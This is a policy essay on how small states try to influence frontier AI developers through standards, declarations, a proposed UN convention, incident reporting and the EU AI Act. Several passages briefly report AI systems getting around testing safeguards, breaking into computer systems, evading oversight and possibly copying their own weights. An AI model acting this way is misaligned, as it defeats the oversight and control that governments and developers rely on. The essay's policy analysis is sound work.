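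The AI Playbook for Small States, which Singapore launched with Rwanda, is written for governments and sets no requirements for companies. RSIS describes it as a compilation of AI strategies from members of the Forum of Small States. A ministry with three people working on AI could use it to avoid starting from nothing, so the playbook's success depends on whether other governments borrow from it.

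There is no well-known case of a frontier developer changing how it trains or releases a model because of AI Verify, the agent framework or the Playbook. Any influence on everyday products would be hard to see from outside, because companies seldom explain why they changed a setting. The influence of ISO/IEC 42119-8 may be easier to see, because developers often describe their red-teaming in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. If OpenAI's or Google's system cards began to follow the specification's method, outsiders could see that Singapore's work had affected how a developer tests its models, or at least how it reports the tests.

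### Standards for frontier risk

Small states know a lot about deploying AI because their hospitals, banks and ministries do it, but they know less about frontier risk. To write a standard for when a developer must stop training a model, drafters would need to know which early test results predict dangerous behaviour later. Most of that evidence is in developers' internal records, and even METR had to omit much of what it saw at Anthropic from its published report.

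Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major European and international AI standards as of July 2026. They cover subjects such as data quality, bias, logging and human oversight. None is specifically about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would not fill that gap, because it covers systems that answer prompts in text, and an AI agent that breaks into a company's network does far more than that.

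In 2024, AI safety institutes seemed like they might take on this work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that they had the expertise and government backing to do so, and that ISO and IEC were slow, typically revising a standard only every five years. It proposed three groups for different tasks. Singapore and the other signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. The United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents. A wider group like SC 42 could standardise subjects that benefit from broad participation, such as methods for interpreting models.

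The institutes' testing has since influenced standards, but in a narrower way. Singapore's proposal for 42119-8 cites the joint exercises their network ran in November 2024 and February 2025 as examples of good practice. Thresholds have been harder to agree on, and in 2026 Tan Kiat How was still urging countries to decide together which test results should trigger extra safeguards. The United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents directly with each other, but did not publish a definition of an incident.

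Of the standards work open to a small state, incident reporting may do the most for frontier safety. SC 42, whose members include American and Chinese experts, is developing ISO/IEC 25870, a standard on what information an AI incident report should contain. Finland or Singapore could supply drafters who make sure the format works for a model that escapes from a test environment as well as for a faulty hiring tool. The US and Chinese governments would still decide what to disclose, but they would have a common format for it.

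### Whether voluntary standards give companies cover

Critics worry that companies will use weak standards to look safe. Teo warned that badly targeted rules can give citizens a "false promise" of protection, and a voluntary test can do the same. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Such a certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing AI, but customers can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

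Companies also help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing those affiliations. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers and that it would check each finished standard, but that it had no power to interfere in the technical content. Its officials may therefore catch a standard that falls short of the law, but they are less likely to notice if a company's employee has steered the committee towards an easy test.

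Small states could partly remedy this, since a public institute in Oslo or Singapore can send experts who don't work for a developer. But the institute would have to pay for years of meetings, which is easier for Google than for a unit with AI Norway's budget.

The best reply to the critics is that without a standard, a company chooses its own test and describes the result as it likes. Once a standard exists, a buyer can ask which steps the company skipped, another tester can repeat the work, and a government can later make the standard compulsory. The EU passed its law before the standards were ready and then had to give companies more time. Teo similarly argues that governments should use imperfect testing tools and improve them while the research continues.

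This reply works only if a government is willing to make voluntary standards binding. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, says Singapore still relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. Singapore's 2025 law on harmful images shows that it will impose duties when it thinks it knows what to require. It could do the same for AI agents in banks by requiring the tests its own framework recommends.

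The critics have a stronger case on frontier models, because a model can do harm during training or testing, before any buyer can insist on a standard. A developer could also use a good result on a public chatbot to suggest that its newest unreleased model is safe. Singapore could make this harder by adding to 42119-8 a requirement that testers list what they had no access to. Anyone who tested only the public chatbot would then have to disclose that they had not tested the model without its safeguards.

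## Do declarations, treaties and laws bind developers abroad?

A government can make a voluntary standard compulsory by passing a law, but Norway and Singapore cannot pass laws for California. In autumn 2026 small states tried to compensate by working with others. Norway and Finland persuaded about 20 countries to sign a joint statement, and Singapore proposed a UN treaty and a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. In November several American companies signed a declaration in Paris. None of these legally bound developers, whereas the EU's AI Act binds those that sell in Europe. Small European states have a modest role in the Act.

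### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a one-page statement. They warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

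1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

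Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by the launch. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

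Half of the 20 countries have fewer than ten million people. Together the 20 have roughly 6% of the world's population and 15% of its economic output. If they all joined the treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, it still could not take effect, because its members must together have at least 20% of each.

By the next day, the list of signatories had grown to 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency. By late October, 22 countries had signed.

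Sweden and Switzerland were not on the launch list either. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence, and Switzerland may have wanted to stay uncommitted before hosting the Geneva summit, but both explanations are guesses.

Some news reports made the statement sound stronger than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, and a Straits Times article described a call for binding international oversight. The word "binding" does not appear in the statement. "Mandatory" appears once, in the demand addressed to companies, but the leaders did not say who would make the testing mandatory. None of them promised to pass a law, and they asked UN members only to explore the idea of the new institution.

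The mild wording probably helped to attract such different governments, but it also raised the question of what a call like this changes. A Norwegian radio presenter put that question to the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, report that he more or less accepted the point. He said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed that week's calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, and asked for practical solutions.

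### Singapore's framework convention

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, because the superpowers were rivals and companies with frontier models had too much money at stake. He wanted safeguards that could keep pace with development instead, and suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he also raised the idea of an institution to set technical standards for AI, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework.

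A framework convention is a treaty that governments agree on in stages. They first settle general aims, definitions and permanent bodies, such as a regular conference of members and a secretariat, and later add specific duties in separate treaties, usually called protocols. A country can join the framework and refuse a protocol, so cautious governments can take part from the beginning.

The best precedent is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying ozone. Two years later they added limits in the Montreal Protocol, along with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. The protocol's members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without every parliament having to ratify the change. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure,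 because a limit on training can become outdated within a year or two.

The climate convention of 1992 is a less encouraging precedent. The United States joined it and later signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but never ratified the protocol. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the convention.

Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in that a handful of companies make the dangerous product. But by 1987 the US government wanted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, and the largest American producer expected to sell substitutes. Today's American government thinks limits on AI would mainly help China, which makes AI look more like climate change in that respect.

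#### A treaty without the powers

Small states could probably get a treaty adopted against American wishes, since the General Assembly can approve a treaty's text by majority vote. The treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with small states such as Austria and Ireland among the leaders, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

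Such treaties can still influence outsiders a little. Governments finished negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines in Oslo, without the United States, Russia or China. The United States then hardly used such mines for decades, partly because the ban had made them disreputable, though in 2024 it decided to supply some to Ukraine. Russia used them heavily in Ukraine, and Finland, which had joined the ban in 2012, left in January 2026 because it wanted mines to defend itself against Russia. A government that gives up something its rival keeps may eventually want it back, and AI could easily produce the same pressure.

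The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration, the EU and Norway signed it on the first day, and Switzerland followed in 2025. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members can apply its duties directly to private companies or use other means, and they need not apply it to national security. It would therefore do little about a company that trained a dangerous model. Singapore's version would have to include the thresholds that the Call for Control mentions, which are the part governments are least likely to agree on.

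Balakrishnan is more hopeful. In October he argued that small and developing countries must help to write the rules, and cited a UN working group on digital security as proof that consensus is still possible (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). Singapore chaired the group from 2021 to 2025, and the United States, China and Russia all accepted its final report. This was a diplomatic success in a difficult period, but the norms for state behaviour that the group worked on are voluntary, which made them much easier to accept than a limit on training would be.

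### Reporting incidents as airlines do

On 28 October, Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial of international AI incident reporting. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider system only after seeing what worked. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions each take on one task, so that they don't have to wait for all 22 countries.

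He compared this to aviation, where people learn from failures in two ways. The first is formal investigation. Under international rules, the country where a serious accident happens leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. So a country that builds no airliners can lead the inquiry into an accident involving an American one, with American officials helping.

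Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator usually does not penalize a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

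Pooling reports is especially useful to small countries, because each sees too few incidents to spot a pattern. Suppose a failure occurs on average once every two years in each of the 22 countries. In a given year, one country has only a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice. Together, the 22 should see about 11 cases, enough to realise that something is wrong with the model and not just with one hospital's software.

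Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that businesses and governments also come across failures and near misses. Existing reporting rules often don't cover these. A trial could start with banks, hospitals and ministries in the participating countries. Its greatest strength is probably that it wouldn't need a developer's permission.

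The comparison with aviation is weaker when the cause is hard to find. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders for investigators to examine. If an AI agent in a Singaporean bank sends money to the wrong account, the bank has its own records, but only the developer can study what happened inside the model. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests, so no bank or hospital could have reported it.

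The scheme therefore needs developers to contribute. On 16 September OpenAI announced that it would track and disclose cases where its models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight, and it published six reports of worrying behaviour. It has also said it backs Singapore's call for transparency about incidents. These are good signs, though OpenAI still decides which incidents outsiders hear about.

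Participants would also have to protect what they learned. If Singapore told 21 governments about a weakness in a model's safeguards and the information leaked, criminals could exploit the weakness. The US government might also cut off foreign users again, as it did in June 2026.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron held a meeting with about 50 participants, most of them by video. They agreed on a declaration that companies as well as governments could sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, which were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), four research and civil society groups, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

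The signatories went further than the Call in some respects. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. If developers do this properly, a small testing team in Oslo could compare several companies' results without access to the models. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation.

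That last promise covers only standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and for OpenAI and Anthropic the most important of these authorities is American. If the US government sets no standard, they have nothing to comply with at home. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

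Even the wording differs between versions. In the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results on "verification" as well as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Canada's version omits "verification". The difference may be a clerical error, but a treaty could not work with such a discrepancy in its text.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Several countries that had supported the Call, including Germany, Denmark and Singapore, were also missing from the first list of signatories. Recruiting companies seems to have been easier than keeping the September coalition together.

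### The plans for 2027

Norway can continue the work in 2027, when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation with frontier safety as its main priority. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Micaelsen's ministry intends to follow up the Call for Control. Six of the region's eight countries, all but Sweden and Lithuania, had signed it at launch. A Nordic-Baltic group would be about the right size for one of Wong's working groups and could start an incident trial without waiting for the UN.

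Its ministers also said in a joint statement that the region relies too heavily on a few digital providers. The two concerns can compete for attention, as happened when the Nordic AI centre turned from responsible AI to adoption. Buying cloud services together would reduce the risk of losing access, but would not make a frontier model safer.

Small states outside Europe have also kept attention on the subject. A UN special summit on AI safety took place in Barbados on 23 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish ministry summarised the main message as developing AI in a human-centred, well-governed way and sharing its benefits more evenly, which is even more general than the Call.

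### What happens to a developer that says no

| Initiative | Who has agreed to it | If a frontier developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 22 countries and the European Commission | No penalty |
| UN framework convention | Nobody yet | No penalty until governments negotiate it, ratify it and pass laws |
| Incident-reporting trial | Nobody yet | The participants have only users' reports |
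| Paris declaration | Six countries and ten companies at first | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | The EU's 27 members | A fine, or removal of the model from the EU market |

American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a developer that publicly promised independent testing and then skipped it might have to defend itself in an American court. But the Paris text is mostly vague, so it would be hard to show that a developer had broken it.

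Even treaties usually bind governments, not companies. If the United States joined Singapore's convention, it would still have to pass a law or use existing powers before OpenAI had to do anything. If it stayed out, the members could act only on what happened in their own territory. This makes the EU the most important test, because American developers want access to its market.

### The EU's AI Act

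The AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the EU market. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Switzerland's Apertus, at roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴, falls just below the line. The developer of a model above it must:

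- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks that it could pose in the EU
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

A July 2025 code of practice sets out the details. A developer that signs it gives the Commission a safety report when it releases a model, and normally has to bring in independent evaluators. If a model's weights leave the company's control, even by the model copying itself, the developer has five days to report it. These commitments already cover much of the Call's first demand.

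OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it, though the Act still binds Meta. Google signed the code, which offers an easier way to show compliance with the Act, but not the Paris declaration, which offered little except goodwill.

#### Enforcement so far

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can have the model withdrawn from the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

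There is no well-known case of the Commission fining a developer or removing a frontier model under these powers. After only four months, that is weak evidence either way, because large EU cases against technology companies often take years. The postponement the EU agreed in 2026 covered only high-risk uses, so it does not show that the Commission has given up on regulating frontier models.

The EU AI Act has two limits that enforcement can't remove. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from running it in the United States. Because the Act's duties depend on putting a model on the market, a developer that kept its most capable model for its own research could also argue that they don't apply.

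#### The part for small European states

Denmark, Finland and Sweden benefit from the EU AI Act, which none of them could have imposed alone. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they don't each need a testing institute like Britain's. Each has a seat on the board that advises the Commission. An independent scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which could lead it to investigate. A Finnish expert on that panel who has good evidence might do more to hold a developer to account than a Finnish institute that can only test the model and publish the result.

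Norway gets EU market rules through the European Economic Area, but not automatically. The EEA's members first have to add the law to their agreement, and Norway then has to pass its own law. The government published a draft of that law for consultation in 2025. Norway can send experts to discuss such EU laws while the EU prepares them, but it can't vote on them.

An earlier case shows how much Norway can do with a law it shares with other countries. In July 2023 its data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them in Norway without their consent, and then fined the company NOK 1 million a day. Meta could easily have afforded the fine, but Norway took the case to the European Data Protection Board, which in October extended the ban to the whole EEA, about 30 countries. By the end of that month Meta had announced a paid version without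 advertising.

It would be harder to repeat this with a frontier model, because European data protection law lets a national authority act first in urgent cases, whereas the AI Act gives the Commission power over general-purpose models. Norwegian officials would have to persuade the Commission with evidence. AI Norway could at least supply that evidence if it gets the money and staff to find serious flaws.

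Switzerland is outside both the EU and the EEA. A Swiss company must follow the Act to sell a model in the EU, and the universities behind Apertus took its transparency rules into account. Swiss customers may also get a safer American model if the developer changes it for the EU and sells the same version everywhere. However, Switzerland has no say in the rules, no seat on the board and no right to see the safety reports that developers send to the Commission. Singapore is in the same position.

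### Why one small market is not enough

If Norway passed a strict law of its own, developers might leave its market rather than comply. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training costs it roughly the same whichever country makes the rule, but it loses less by leaving a small market than a large one. If a developer makes a profit of R a year in a country before paying the C a year that the country's rule costs, and it cares only about money, it stays when R > C.

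Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer $500 million a year. If the EU imposes the rule and the developer earns $10 billion a year there, it will object but comply. Norway's economy is about a fortieth the size of the EU's, and Singapore's is only slightly larger than Norway's. The developer might earn $250 million a year in Norway, so if Norway imposed the same rule, it would do better to leave. Its departure would hurt Norwegian businesses but barely affect its own finances.

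Companies do leave markets over such calculations. When Canada, with about 40 million people, passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. A rule can still work if complying costs little. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT that year, and OpenAI restored it within about a month, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The changes were cheap and didn't require OpenAI to train a different model.

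A small state can act alone if it asks for something a developer can easily provide, such as a report whenever a model causes a serious incident in Norway. It can also set terms for its own public purchases. A rule requiring developers to delay a release or retrain a model would need a much larger market behind it. Even the EU's market would not be large enough if a developer thought the rule would make it lose the race to its competitors.

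### American opposition

In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. American opposition changes the calculation above, because a country that regulates may face tariffs or restrictions on chips as well as the loss of the developer's services.

In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, when Trump broke off trade talks. Canada dropped the tax two days later. Switzerland's experience with US tariffs shows how exposed a small economy is on its own, though it had nothing to do with AI. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, while the EU had negotiated 15%. The Swiss got the EU's rate in November, after promising $200 billion of investment in the United States.

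The EU has resisted American pressure somewhat better. In December 2025 it fined Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms, despite American warnings. Later that month the US barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country. The fine was small for a company of that size, and the US punished only a few individuals. Leicht's prediction that Europe will stop enforcing its AI rules once they become expensive has therefore not been properly tested.

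Nobody seems to have suffered for signing the Call for Control or the Paris declaration, and Bessent even attended the Paris meeting. This is not a sign of influence, because Washington has little reason to punish a statement that places no burden on American companies. It could react quite differently if an incident trial began to publish embarrassing facts about American models, or if the Commission ordered one off the market.

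The developers' own commitments are the best evidence on the other side. By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators work inside their companies and had promised independent evaluation at the Paris meeting, and OpenAI had also supported Singapore on incidents. But Amodei had proposed third-party evaluators before Støre and Stubb published the Call, and Anthropic announced METR's access more than three weeks before the Paris meeting. The companies were also responding to their own accidents, their staff and a worried American public. The small states may have made the promises a little firmer by getting companies to repeat them in front of governments, but it is hard to credit them with more.

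### What success would look like by 2028

Counting signatures would be a poor test of whether declarations bind developers abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe AI risks, as the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records. The United States and Switzerland were among them. Two years later, after an American election, neither was on the first list of signatories for the Call or the Paris declaration.

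The earliest answer should come from the incident trial. By the end of 2027, its participants should have a set of agreed categories, a secure way to exchange reports and some reports to share. The trial would clearly be working if a developer reported an incident that no law required it to disclose, and another country or company used the warning to prevent the same failure. Wong's practical approach will have proved no faster than a treaty if the participants are still discussing definitions in 2028.

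The main test of the Paris declaration is its public collection of evaluations. The collection would be valuable if it held comparable results, both good and bad, for several developers' newest models, and if Google, Meta or a Chinese developer had joined. If it held only a few flattering reports, that would prove CeSIA right.

A UN convention is unlikely to be in force by 2028, so a fair test of Singapore's idea is whether formal negotiations have begun by then. The negotiations would need a deadline, a draft that includes capability thresholds, and the participation of the United States and China. If the General Assembly has only passed another resolution in favour of human-centred AI, the idea will have failed for now.

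The EU faces the hardest test of whether a law can bind developers abroad. By 2028 the Commission will have had its enforcement powers for about two years, and there will almost certainly have been more incidents. If it orders an American developer to fix or withhold a frontier model, the developer complies, and the Commission upholds the order despite an American threat, a foreign law will have bound an American company on something it cared about. If there are serious incidents and the Commission opens no case, small states will have little reason to expect more from a weaker agreement.
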